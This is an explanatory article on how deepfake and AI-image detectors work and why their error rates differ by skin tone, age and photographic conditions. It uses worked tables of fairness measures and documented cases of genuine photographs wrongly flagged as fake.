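# Unequal Errors of Deepfake and AI-Image Detectors by Skin Tone, Age and Photographic Conditions

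## How detectors reach a verdict and how they go wrong

A deepfake detector is a program that scores how likely it is that software made or altered a picture or video. Fact-checkers use detectors on pictures that circulate online, platforms use them on uploads, and firms that identify customers over video use them to catch impostors. All detectors sometimes flag genuine media as fake and sometimes let fakes through. Auditors want to know whether those mistakes are evenly distributed. A detector might err more often on dark skin than on light skin, on a child or an eighty-year-old than on a student, or on a dim, heavily compressed phone picture than on a studio portrait, and its overall accuracy might not reveal this.

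### Synthetic faces and edited photographs

Older fakes nearly all show faces. *A Survey of Defenses against AI-generated Visual Media* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists four techniques. A face swap puts one person's face onto another person's head. An expression swap keeps the person but changes their facial expression, often by transferring the movements of someone else, called the driver. Attribute editing alters a feature such as hair or apparent age, and whole-face synthesis creates the face of a person who never existed. Newer generators produce entire scenes from a written prompt, and some animate a single still portrait so that it appears to speak along with a recording.

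AI-edited photographs are harder to classify, such as a genuine picture in which software has removed a bystander, replaced the sky or smoothed the skin. Edits range from a phone automatically sharpening faces to a user replacing a face, with no obvious point at which a photograph becomes fake. An auditor therefore has to decide which edits count as fake before counting any errors.

### What different detectors read

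Most detectors are classifiers, neural networks that a developer trains on many real and fake examples until they can separate the two. Deng and colleagues catalogue the traces that these networks pick up. Blending a new face into old footage leaves a seam. Many generators build a picture by enlarging a small one, and this up-sampling leaves periodic patterns in the image's frequency spectrum, whereas a real photograph's spectrum falls off smoothly. In video, consecutive frames may not match, or the lips may drift out of sync with the sound. JPEG compression or a slight blur can wipe out the high-frequency traces. Developers usually don't specify which traces the network should use, so it can learn any difference that separates the real examples from the fake ones. If the real examples all came from one camera and the fakes did not, the network can learn to recognize the camera instead.

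Watermark readers work differently. The company that runs an image generator adds an invisible pattern to each picture, and a matching program later looks for that pattern. The best-known system is Google's SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how one neural network writes the mark onto the finished image and a second one reads it. The team tested a version for outside partners on 10,000 photographs under 30 common alterations, including changes of colour, added noise and loss of quality. With the threshold set so that the reader wrongly reported a mark in 0.1% of unmarked images, it found 99.72% of marked ones even at the most severe settings. Google ran this test itself, and it covered everyday alterations. EBU Spotlight, a guide from the European Broadcasting Union, notes that internet users have built tools that they say remove the mark.

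Those figures count only watermarked images. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reported that Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October 2026, and that it covers content from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow. Fakes from other generators carry no such mark, so a clean scan does not prove that a file is human-made, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. A detector that reads watermarks almost perfectly can therefore still miss most of the fakes in a test set if the auditor chose mostly generators it does not cover.

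Some video detectors look for a pulse. Each heartbeat changes the volume of blood in the skin, and because blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, the colour of the face changes slightly, enough for an ordinary camera to record. Melanin absorbs light too, so the signal may be fainter in dark skin. Qi and colleagues (2020) conjectured in *DeepRhythm* that manipulation would disrupt or break this rhythm. Later evidence has weakened this conjecture. In *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, Seibold and colleagues (2025) filmed twelve people, some with an electrocardiogram running, and made deepfakes from the recordings. The fakes carried a valid heart rate that correlated with that of the driver, the person whose recorded movements animate the fake.

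That leaves fakes animated from a still portrait, which have no driver video from which to inherit a pulse, so a pulse detector should do best on them. *Pulse or Provenance?* (Harraq and Aldwairi, 2026) tested this case. A crude trace of the face's colour over time separated real from fake almost perfectly, but so did the same trace from the background. Software designed to extract a pulse did worse than either. Adding an artificial heartbeat to the fakes raised the share that passed as real only from 2.0% to 2.5%. The signal was a frame-to-frame colour flicker, mostly faster than any heartbeat. Face-colour detectors trained on one collection also labelled over 99% of the real videos in another as fake, apparently because they had learned to recognise where a video came from. These detectors were rebuilt versions, not the published systems, but the result is a good reason not to accept a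 detector's stated rationale as evidence of what it measures.

People now also ask general AI chatbots that accept images whether a picture is real. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) tested six such models, since superseded, on 50 real and 350 synthetic portraits. Their mean accuracy on single images ranged from 56.8% to 78.8%, where guessing would give about 50%. The six averaged 50.4% on portraits from the generator whose images were hardest to detect. One researcher checked a sample of the models' written reasons and found them as coherent for wrong verdicts as for right ones, so a fluent explanation is little evidence that the verdict is correct.

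A single answer can come from more than one kind of detector. When a user asks Google's Gemini app whether a picture is AI-generated, the app checks for the SynthID mark and also applies the model's own reasoning (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). An error rate for that app therefore combines the errors of two different methods.

### From picture to verdict

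Face classifiers follow a fairly standard routine. For a video it runs like this:

1. The software samples frames at even intervals. *Unlocking the Hidden Potential of CLIP in Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2025) uses 32 per video.
2. A separate program, the face finder, locates the faces in each frame and keeps the largest.
3. The software rotates and shifts that face into a standard position, using landmarks such as the corners of the eyes.
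4. It cuts out the face with a margin, often 1.3 times the size of the face box, and resizes the cut-out to a small square, typically 224 or 256 pixels a side.
5. The neural network gives each cut-out a score between 0 and 1.
6. The software averages the frame scores into one score for the video: for K frames with scores p₁ to p_K, the video's score is (p₁ + … + p_K) / K.
7. It compares that average with a threshold. In *Beyond Frame-Level Accuracy* (2026), as in much of the literature, the threshold is 0.5, and anything above it counts as fake.

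For a still photograph, detectors skip the sampling and averaging steps. Some, particularly those for AI-generated images of any kind, also skip the crop and score the whole picture.

Errors can arise before the network processes a picture. If the face finder misses a face, the picture gets no score, and an auditor who leaves such pictures out of the count may drop more from one group than from another. Harraq and Aldwairi's face finder failed on at most 1% of the videos in one collection and on 2 to 3% in another. These rates are small, but they are enough to matter when the error rates under study are themselves a few per cent. *DeepfakeBench* (2023), a widely used testing toolkit, warns that a wide margin around the face can lead a network to learn the surroundings, while a narrow one can cut off part of the face. Shrinking a large picture discards fine detail, and enlarging a tiny one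 adds detail that was not there. Averaging frame scores can hide manipulation confined to a few frames. If 4 frames out of 32 are manipulated and score 0.9 while the other 28 score 0.2, the video's score is 0.29 and the verdict is "real".

### Two errors and one threshold

Suppose that an auditor runs an imaginary detector on 1,000 real and 1,000 fake images. The false positive rate is the share of the real images that the detector flags as fake. The false negative rate is the share of the fakes that it passes as real; one minus this is the true positive rate, the share of fakes caught. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged images that really are fake. All three depend on the threshold:

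| Threshold | Real images flagged | Fakes missed | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 150 | 80 | 15% | 8% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 5% | 20% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 450 | 1% | 45% | 98% |

Every row uses the same detector and the same 2,000 scores. When the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the detector wrongly flags 140 fewer real pictures as fake but misses 370 more fakes. Changing the threshold can't improve both error rates at once, which would require a better detector.

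Precision also depends on how common fakes are. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags 50 real images and 800 fakes, so its precision is 94%. If it were given 1,000 real images and only 10 fakes, then with the same error rates it would flag the same 50 real images and about 8 fakes, and its precision would drop to 14%.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real image, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Joining the points from the table's three rows with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.93.

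That is a respectable figure, but it can overstate how well a detector works in practice. Most of the area under the curve comes from thresholds that nobody would use, because they flag a third or a half of all genuine pictures. For this reason *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) also gives the share of fakes caught at a 1% false positive rate, which is 58% for its image detector and only 24% for its video detector. A detector's score is also not a reliable estimate of the probability that a sample is fake. On one test in the same evaluation, the model's average score was about 0.65, although about 87% of the samples were fake.

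A threshold that worked on last year's material may be wrong for this year's. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) models the problem as a constant shift: fakes from a new generator differ from the training fakes in a consistent way, so their scores are too low or too high by roughly the same amount. If that holds, a small sample of the new material is enough to estimate the shift and correct the threshold. But moving the threshold can also increase false alarms. In *LAION-Mobile* (2026), a test on smartphone photographs, some detectors raised almost no false alarms at a threshold of 0.5 because they called nearly everything real. After the testers refitted the thresholds to recent synthetic images, those detectors flagged more than half of the genuine photographs. A false positive rate therefore means little without the threshold and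 the false negative rate.

### What an average hides

The images in the middle row of the table, at a threshold of 0.5, can be divided between two groups of people. Group A supplies 900 real images and 900 fakes, and group B supplies the remaining 100 of each.

| Group | Real images flagged | False positive rate | Fakes missed | False negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 900 | 2.2% | 195 of 900 | 21.7% | 88.1% |
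| B | 30 of 100 | 30% | 5 of 100 | 5% | 82.5% |
| Both | 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 200 of 1,000 | 20% | 87.5% |

A product page would print the figures in the bottom row, which are roughly group A's because group A makes up nine tenths of the test. The detector is over thirteen times as likely to wrongly flag a real photograph as fake when it shows someone in group B rather than group A, a gap of nearly 28 percentage points. Accuracy by group hardly shows this gap, because the detector also catches more of group B's fakes and the two differences partly cancel.

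Computing the AUC separately for each group might not expose the gap either. If the detector scores all of group B's images slightly higher, real and fake alike, their order and the group's AUC stay the same, but more genuine pictures cross the threshold and are flagged as fake. Applying the same correction to both groups cannot fix this, because each needs a different one.

Audits of synthetic-media detectors often compare errors by the subject's skin tone and age and by capture conditions, meaning the picture's lighting, camera, resolution, compression and editing. These factors tend to be correlated in collected photographs. One group's pictures may come from older cameras or worse-lit rooms, so a difference in errors that appears to come from skin tone may partly come from lighting. An audit of a particular detector therefore needs to measure how often it flags real pictures and misses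 fakes in each group, at the threshold its users set, and how much of the difference remains when capture conditions are similar.

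## What a wrong verdict costs, and whom

The right threshold for a detector depends on which error does more damage, which depends on what people do with the verdict. A platform may act on millions of uploads without human review, while a fact-checker may spend an afternoon on one doubtful picture. An auditor therefore has to know how the detector will be used before choosing which errors to count.

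On 21 October 2026, two weeks after Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that the tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them denied this. Google updated the detector after the investigation. Even at the 0.1% false positive rate in Google's published test, a million scans of unmarked pictures would produce 1,000 false reports, and political opponents have a motive to scan every picture a politician posts.

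Full Fact called the images "apparently real", but a poster's denial is weaker proof than an untouched camera file. A detector can also be right when the denial is honest, because an assistant or a phone app may have retouched the picture. In an earlier case, Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* examined a photograph that John Swinney of the Scottish National Party had shared from a press call. Agency photographs of a very similar scene showed a noticeably darker billboard. Asked whether AI had edited the picture, the party said that it had quickly enhanced a billboard obscured by sunlight and that the people were real, but it did not address the question about AI. A verdict of "edited" might be accurate about such a billboard and still lead readers to believe that the event never took place.

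### Platforms that label or remove

When a platform wrongly labels a genuine picture as synthetic, it tells the uploader's followers that the uploader posted a fake. If it removes the picture, the uploader also loses the audience for it, and perhaps income. Missed fakes harm viewers, but they do the most harm to the person shown, for instance in a fabricated sexual image or a fake endorsement of a scam. Wrongful removal harms an uploader more than a wrong label does, so a platform can reasonably require a higher detector score for removal than for labelling.

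Instagram's "AI Content" label has produced both errors. According to gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, users found the label on photographs edited with ordinary tools, such as Canva's background remover, while AI-generated pictures went without it. The cause is unclear. Instagram's system may have misread the files' metadata, or its detection model may be too broad. Missed fakes do more harm on a platform that labels AI images, because viewers used to the labels may take an unlabelled fake for a photograph.

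### Newsrooms and fact-checkers

A newsroom that misses a fake may publish it. The risk is routine, since AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of what the British charity Full Fact checks, according to its *What’s the harm?* (2026). Detectors help. When a picture of US Senator Mitch McConnell in distress in a hospital bed spread online, the fact-checking site Snopes showed it was fabricated by finding a SynthID watermark in the file, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

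The same technology has also given contradictory answers. In January, The Intercept (2026) used Google's Gemini chatbot to check a doctored photograph of an arrested activist crying, which the White House had posted. Gemini's first answer was that the image contained markers of Google's AI tools, but in the third test its answer was that the image was not made with Google's AI. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, later traced another inconsistency to the chatbot. He opened four chats, uploaded a real file and an AI-generated one to each in varying order, and asked about the watermark each time. Gemini repeated its verdict on the first file for the second, so real media was labelled AI and vice versa. Google told him on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the fault, and his own tests appeared to confirm this. Before then, anyone who checked several files in one chat could have reached a wrong conclusion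 about any file after the first.

A false positive in a newsroom hurts the photographer, and it hurts the people whose experience the picture documents. Wars have supplied many of the known cases:

- In October 2023 a free detector labelled as AI-generated a photograph that Israel said showed the burnt corpse of a baby killed by Hamas. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, found no sign of AI in it, as 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors* reported.
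- AI tools flagged authentic photographs of mass graves in Iran as manipulated or unreal, according to a Guardian report that Gavilan, in *This Is Why We Still Can’t Trust AI Image Detectors 100%*, describes.
- During the 2026 Iran war, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. The detector Hive rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and hostile users presented that figure as proof of his death.

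Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*) compared the café video with other pictures and videos from the same place and established that it was authentic. Someone appeared to have blurred the background with a filter or a light edit, which probably caused Hive's error. Hive's score of 96.9% was not a reliable probability.

Blachez and colleagues at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, also ran a small test. They gave five commercial detectors 15 authentic photographs related to the war, from outlets such as Reuters and the Associated Press, and counted any score of 50% or more as a verdict of AI. ScamAI flagged six, ZeroGPT three, AI or Not one, and Hive and Sightengine none. In total, that is 10 false positives in 75 verdicts, or 13%. The sample is too small to rank the tools, because a detector that makes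 no mistakes on 15 photographs could still have an underlying false positive rate of about 20%.

The team then had AI tools alter each photograph, once lightly and once so heavily that its meaning changed. Sightengine, which had no false positives, caught only 5 of the 15 heavily altered pictures, while AI or Not caught all 15. Hive, the only other tool with no false positives, caught more than half. A newsroom that chose its tool by false positives alone could therefore have missed two thirds of the serious fakes. Hive and Sightengine flagged 27% of the lightly edited pictures, which had improved lighting and blurred backgrounds, and ScamAI flagged 93%. The tools disagreed on 35 of the 45 images. ZeroGPT's chief executive blamed false positives on resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, and said that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these qualities.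 If he is right, the detector is especially likely to flag genuine photographs from conflict zones, where authenticity matters a great deal.

In a larger test, The New York Times ran more than 1,000 checks. Thompson's *Do tools that claim to detect AI fakes work?* reported that many tools did well on some AI content, but none was accurate enough to give users complete confidence. General chatbots also make mistakes. Full Fact counted 39 major chatbot errors in five months of 2026, including a verdict that an AI-generated image was real.

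### Identity checks by selfie

Banks, lenders and delivery apps often ask a customer for a selfie or a short video. Software compares the face with an identity document, and a detector may look for signs that the face is synthetic. A missed fake hurts the person whose identity was stolen, and then the firm that lent the money or opened the account. In February 2024 Hong Kong police described a scheme in which fraudsters used eight stolen identity cards to make 90 loan applications and register 54 bank accounts. They used deepfakes to trick facial recognition at least 20 times (Chen and Magramo, 2024, *Finance worker pays out $25 million after video call with deepfake 'chief financial officer'*, CNN).

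A false positive locks a genuine customer out of an account, a loan or a day's work. The customer may learn only that the check failed, so these errors are less visible to the public than a wrongly flagged war photograph. The closest well-known case involves face-matching software, not a deepfake detector. In 2021, Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Britain, lost access to the Uber Eats app he needed for work after a failed selfie check. He brought a discrimination claim with the support of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which announced in March 2024 that he had received a settlement. Because the case settled, no tribunal ruled on whether the software worked worse on dark skin.

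### Courts and police

In court, the harm depends on who offers the recording. A false positive on a bystander's video of police violence hurts the victim and protects the officers. If a defendant offers a video as an alibi, a false positive could help convict an innocent person, and a missed fake could free a guilty one. If the prosecution offers the video, the effects are reversed.

Police can also accuse the person who supplied the recording of fabricating it. In March 2021 prosecutors in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, accused Raffaela Spone of altering images of girls on her daughter's cheerleading squad, including a video that showed one of them vaping. News outlets around the world covered the story of the "deepfake cheerleader mom". Two months later the prosecutors admitted they could not prove the video was fake, as Harwell (2021) reported in *The Washington Post*. The harassment case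 went ahead without that claim. The accusation had rested on a police officer's own examination of the clip rather than a detector's score, which might have corrected the officer's mistake or made it look scientific.

After Myanmar's coup in early 2021, a video appeared in which Phyo Min Thein, a senior politician arrested by the military, said he had given the deposed leader Aung San Suu Kyi money and gold. His voice sounded odd and the picture was distorted. University of Notre Dame's *The World Needs Deepfake Experts to Stem This Chaos* reports that online detectors put the chance of a deepfake above 90%, and MediaCommons' *Deepfakes claims, deepfake detection and the forensic mindset* says these results reinforced claims already spreading on Facebook and Twitter that the video was fake. Sam Gregory, of the human rights group WITNESS, judged that a real, forced confession was more likely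 and that compression had caused the visual flaws, according to Coconuts' *Is this guy for real?*. His expert judgement is not proof, but if he was right, the detectors gave viewers the wrong reason to distrust the video and drew attention away from the possibility that soldiers had coerced a prisoner.

### The liar's dividend

The law professors Danielle Citron and Bobby Chesney coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit guilty people gain by dismissing true evidence as fake. The excuse sounds more plausible as fakes become more convincing and the public hears more about them. According to PoliticsHome, Donald Trump tried something similar in 2017, when he cast doubt on the genuine recording in which he boasted of grabbing women.

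Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the tactic in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians and then saw a hypothetical response from the politician. Some responses falsely claimed that the story was misinformation, either by stressing that nobody can know what is true or by rallying supporters against opponents and the media. Both approaches won the politician more support than silence or an apology when participants read about the scandal in text, but the effect largely disappeared when they saw video evidence.

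That last result is somewhat reassuring but may be outdated. The experiments predate the video generators now in wide use, and viewers who know what those generators can do may be more willing to doubt a recording. The politicians in the experiments also offered no technical evidence. A detector's false positive would give a liar what looks like independent confirmation, and the experiments did not measure how much that would help.

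Such confirmation is easy to find. In the NewsGuard test, three tools made ten false positives in total, and ScamAI alone flagged six photographs, so at least one tool labelled between 6 and 10 of the 15 genuine pictures as AI. Anyone who wanted to discredit one of those pictures could have tried each tool and published only the result that suited them. Other people imitate the analysis. In March 2026 anlen and Alimardani (2026) described people using technical-looking analyses to discredit authentic evidence from the Iran war, including an image that purported to be a heatmap of a photograph taken in Iran.

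In some prominent cases, courts have so far resisted claims that real recordings are fake. *People are trying to claim real videos are deepfakes. The courts are not amused* (Bond, 2023), an NPR report, describes a lawsuit over a fatal crash in which Tesla's lawyers suggested that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument. Two defendants charged over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 also suggested that AI might have produced or altered the videos that showed them there, and both were found guilty.

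People also call real pictures fake in good faith, or at least without proof of bad faith. During the 2026 Makerfield by-election in Britain, two versions of a picture circulated, showing Reform UK members with a banner about Jimmy Savile, the broadcaster and sexual abuser. An MP and others said the second was the original, implying that anyone who shared the first had shared a fake. Full Fact's *Row over ‘Jimmy Savile’ banner images in Makerfield by-election* found that the second had been edited and found no evidence that anyone had faked the first. A councillor in the picture apologised, but many posts making the false claim stayed online uncorrected.

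This climate of doubt harms ordinary people too. Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old in Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family in 2025 when users decided that he was an AI creation invented by scammers. Gizmodo reported that they kept calling him fake however much proof he posted. A detector's false positive would especially harm someone in his position, because it would seem to confirm a suspicion that already threatened his income.

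### How many people a gap would reach

Published error rates allow a rough count of how a gap between groups would affect a platform's users. Trinh and Liu (2021), in *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection*, audited several detectors, one of which flagged 6.8% of real white men's faces and 22.4% of real Asian women's. It caught 89.8% of the fakes showing white men and 92.7% of those showing Asian women. Suppose that a platform runs this detector on 100,000 uploads from each group, and that 1% of them are fake:

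| | White men | Asian women |
|---|---|---|
| Real uploads | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Real uploads flagged | 6,732 | 22,176 |
| Fake uploads | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fakes caught | 898 | 927 |
| Fakes missed | 102 | 73 |
| Precision | 11.8% | 4.0% |

The platform would wrongly flag about 6,700 real pictures of white men and 22,200 of Asian women. One in every eight or nine flagged pictures of the men would be fake, and one in every 25 of the women. The detector would also miss 29 fewer fakes of Asian women than of white men, a small gain compared with the more than 15,000 additional real pictures it would wrongly flag.

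If 10% of uploads were fake, precision would rise to 59% for white men and 31% for Asian women. A newsroom that checks only suspicious pictures therefore gets more reliable flags than a platform that scans everything, but the ratio between the two groups' false positive rates stays the same, at about 3.3.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates of what any platform does today. The detector dates from 2021, the faces came from research collections, and Trinh and Liu set its threshold on a different collection. A platform that scanned every upload would probably choose a stricter threshold, which would flag fewer real pictures in both groups and could raise or lower the ratio between the groups' rates.

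No one has proven that a demographic gap in error rates caused any of the false accusations described above. The recorded explanations are compression in the Myanmar video, a blurred background in Netanyahu's, and a fault in how Gemini reported results. Manjang's claim came closest to alleging such a gap, but it concerned face matching and ended in a settlement. Audits have measured unequal error rates and journalists have documented false accusations, but the link between the two remains an inference.

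In the worked example, about 70% of the false flags on Asian women would not have occurred at the rate for white men, but no one could tell from a single flag whether it was one of them. An investigator would need the platform's records of flagged uploads, a reliable way to tell which were real, and enough of them from each group, taken under similar conditions, to compare the rates.

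## Choosing which errors to compare and how to measure the gap

To compare groups, an auditor has to choose which error rates to look at and how to combine several groups' rates into a single number. Researchers use at least six measures for this. Different measures can rank the same detectors in opposite orders, so a published "fairness score" means little to a reader who does not know its formula.

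### Six measures on one table

Suppose that an imaginary detector judges 4,000 images of people from three groups, with the same threshold for everyone.

| Group | Real images | Real flagged | False positive rate | Fakes | Fakes caught | True positive rate | Accuracy | Share of all images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 93% | 47% |
| B | 600 | 60 | 10% | 400 | 380 | 95% | 92% | 44% |
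| C | 400 | 20 | 5% | 600 | 480 | 80% | 86% | 50% |
| All | 2,000 | 120 | 6% | 2,000 | 1,760 | 88% | 91% | 47% |

In the formulas below, FPR_g is the false positive rate in group g, and FPR without a subscript is the rate over all real images. TPR is the true positive rate and ACC is accuracy.

1. The summed false positive deviation adds up each group's distance from the overall rate: Σ |FPR_g − FPR| = 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 points.
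2. Max equalized odds is the larger of two gaps, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates, each between the highest and lowest group: max(95 − 80, 10 − 4) = 15 points.
3. The sum of the two gaps adds them instead: (95 − 80) + (10 − 4) = 21 points.
4. The accuracy gap, also called overall accuracy equality, is max ACC_g − min ACC_g = 93 − 86 = 7 points.
5. The demographic parity gap compares the share of each group's images that the detector flags, whether they are real or fake: 50 − 44 = 6 points.
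6. Worst-group accuracy is min ACC_g, the accuracy of the group that the detector serves worst: 86%.

"Equalized odds" means that every group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Ju, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fairness in Deepfake Detection*, used the summed deviation and the gap between the highest and lowest false positive rates, which is 6 points here. Lin, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Face*, trained and tested 12 detectors on about 1.6 million face images and reported max equalized odds, the accuracy gap and the demographic parity gap. The sum of the two gaps comes from Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026), in *FYC*.

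Which group is worst off depends on the measure. Real people in group B are flagged most often, while group C has the most missed fakes and the lowest accuracy. Demographic parity compares how often each group's images are flagged, whether real or fake, and by this measure group B looks the least suspected because it supplied the fewest fakes. A perfect detector would flag 50% of group A's images, 40% of B's and 60% of C's, and this 20-point gap would make it less fair by demographic parity than the flawed detector in the table. Ezeakunne and colleagues point out that a detector can satisfy demographic parity by flagging every group at the same rate, whether or not the flags are correct.

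Accuracy also depends on the share of images that are fake, which is half in the table. If only 1% were fake and the error rates stayed the same, accuracy would be 95.9% in group A, 90.1% in B and 94.9% in C, so B would have the lowest accuracy instead of C. If a test set has a different share of fakes than the images the detector is used on, comparing accuracy can therefore misidentify the worst-served group.

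Papers also use the name "equal odds" for two different formulas. Ju and colleagues and Lin and colleagues add up every group's deviation from the overall rate, for both true and false positives, which gives 24 points on the table. Ezeakunne and colleagues add the two gaps, which gives 21, and treat the two results as the same measure. They are the same when there are only two groups, because the overall rate lies between the groups' rates and the two deviations add up to the gap. Each further group adds a term to the sum of deviations but may leave the gaps unchanged. Lin and colleagues report an equal-odds score of 24.3 points across six groups of gender and skin tone for Xception, an image-classification network that many detectors build on. The gaps calculated from their own group rates for that detector add up to only 12.6. A reader who compared the two kinds of score could conclude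 that a detector's unfairness had halved when nothing had changed.

### Disagreements on real detectors

Of the 12 detectors tested on AI-Face, UnivFD, which is built on the general-purpose image model CLIP, had the best max equalized odds across skin tones, at 2.6 points, but its accuracy gap of 2.7 points ranked tenth. PG-FDD, which was designed for fairness, had the smallest accuracy gap, at 0.9 points, but its max equalized odds was 6.5. It flagged real faces least often in the same skin-tone group where it missed the most fakes, so the two differences partly cancelled out in its accuracy.

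A method that reduces one gap can widen another. *Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions* (2025) tested a fairness method on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated videos. Across racial groups, the method cut the demographic parity gap, which compares how often the detector flags each group, from 7.0 points to 2.4. But it raised the summed false positive deviation, which compares mistakes on real faces, from 17.5 to 18.7. Ezeakunne and colleagues instead trained their detector to narrow differences on real images only. It beat the 12 AI-Face detectors on 18 of 21 measures of fairness and performance, and the other three were all demographic parity gaps.

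Pooling results across forgery methods can also hide a gap. In *Thinking Racial Bias in Fair Forgery Detection*, Liu, Wang and colleagues give an example in which a detector's accuracy differs by 20 points between races on one forgery method and by 22 points on another, but the detector is more accurate on a different race for each method. When the two methods are pooled, the gap is 13.5 points. They recommend computing the gap for each forgery method and then averaging the gaps.

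Two training runs of the same detector can also give very different gaps. When Ju and colleagues trained one detector five times, the largest difference in false positive rates between groups defined by race and gender averaged 24 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 9. If a method appears to narrow the gap by 5 points in a single run, the change may only reflect variation between runs.

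### Differences, ratios and the four-fifths rule

In the table, group B's false positive rate is 6 percentage points higher than group A's, or 2.5 times as high. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) use the ratio in *FairReL* to report that a standard detector flagged real faces of Black women over three times as often as those of white men.

The difference between two groups' error rates gives the number of extra people affected, here 6 more in every 100 who upload a real picture. The ratio gives the relative burden, and it can be large even when both rates are tiny. Rates of 0.1% and 0.4% differ fourfold, but the gap is only 3 people in 1,000. Rates of 20% and 25% differ by a factor of 1.25, and the gap is 50 people in 1,000. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures, but the size of the difference does not. The detector catches 95% of fakes in group B and 80% in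 group C, a difference of 15 points and a ratio of about 1.2. It misses 5% and 20%, which is also a difference of 15 points but a ratio of 4.

Liu and colleagues divide each gap by the detector's accuracy on that forgery method, because they argue that a 10-point gap is worse when accuracy is 20% than when it is 80%. The relative gaps in those two cases are 0.5 and 0.125. This measure is useful for seeing how badly a group fares compared with the detector's usual performance, but the undivided gap is the right number for counting people harmed.

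Some auditors borrow a cut-off from US employment law. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate was generally evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.67, which is below the 0.8 cut-off. The guidelines treated this as a rule of thumb, so smaller differences could still count as adverse impact, and larger ones might not if they were based on few applicants.

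The rule works badly for detectors. For someone with a real picture, the equivalent of being hired is having the detector pass it as real. In the table, the detector passes 96% of group A's real images and 90% of group B's, a ratio of 0.94. The detector that Trinh and Liu audited in 2021 flagged real Asian women's faces over three times as often as real white men's. But it passed 77.6% of the women's faces and 93.2% of the men's, a ratio of 0.83, which satisfies the rule. Any detector with a false positive rate of 20% or less in every group will satisfy it, even if the rate in one group is zero.

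Applying the rule to the error rates themselves creates the opposite problem. Rates of 0.10% and 0.13% would fail, although they differ by 3 people in 10,000. Auditors can avoid both problems by reporting each group's error rates and the difference and ratio between groups, and by judging the gap by the harm it causes.

### When false positives come first

Ju and colleagues prioritized false positives because real uploads outnumber fakes on social media, and because a wrong accusation can bring suspicion and legal or social trouble. To see how strong this argument is, we can return to the platform that receives 100,000 uploads from each group, 1% of them fake. Each group then has 99,000 real uploads and 1,000 fakes.

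With the table's error rates, the platform would wrongly flag 9,900 real pictures from group B and 3,960 from group A, a difference of 5,940. It would miss 200 fakes from group C and 50 from group B, a difference of 150. The gap in missed fakes would therefore be the more serious one only if a missed fake did about 40 times as much harm as a false flag. If p is the share of uploads that are fake, the break-even point is

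(1 − p) / p × (gap in false positive rates) / (gap in true positive rates).

At 1% fakes, the ratio is 99 × 6 / 15, or 39.6. It falls to 3.6 at 10% fakes and 0.4 at 50%. Max equalized odds and the sum of the two gaps give a point of either error the same weight, which in effect assumes that half of all uploads are fake and that both errors are equally harmful.

Missing a fake can pass the 40-fold test when the fake is a sexual image or is used to take out a loan in a stolen name, especially if a false flag only sends the picture to a human reviewer. Missed fakes also matter more where fakes are common, as in a newsroom that checks only doubtful pictures, and for groups that forgers target more often.

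An audit that compares only false positive rates can miss a drop in the share of fakes a detector catches. Ju and colleagues tuned their fairness methods by the summed deviation in false positive rates. On Celeb-DF, a collection of celebrity face swaps, the version that used demographic labels narrowed the largest gap in false positive rates from 11.8 points to 3.8, but the share of fakes caught fell from 95.8% to 84.5%. They suspected that their choice of measure caused the drop, and tuning by equal odds instead improved the share of fakes caught.

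Some test sets allow only one type of error. Casual Conversations v2, which Lin and colleagues used to test detectors on new material, contains only real faces. Accuracy on it is therefore one minus the false positive rate, and a program that called everything real would score 100%. The 68% they report for UnivFD means that it flagged about 32% of real faces as fake.

### Why no detector can satisfy every measure

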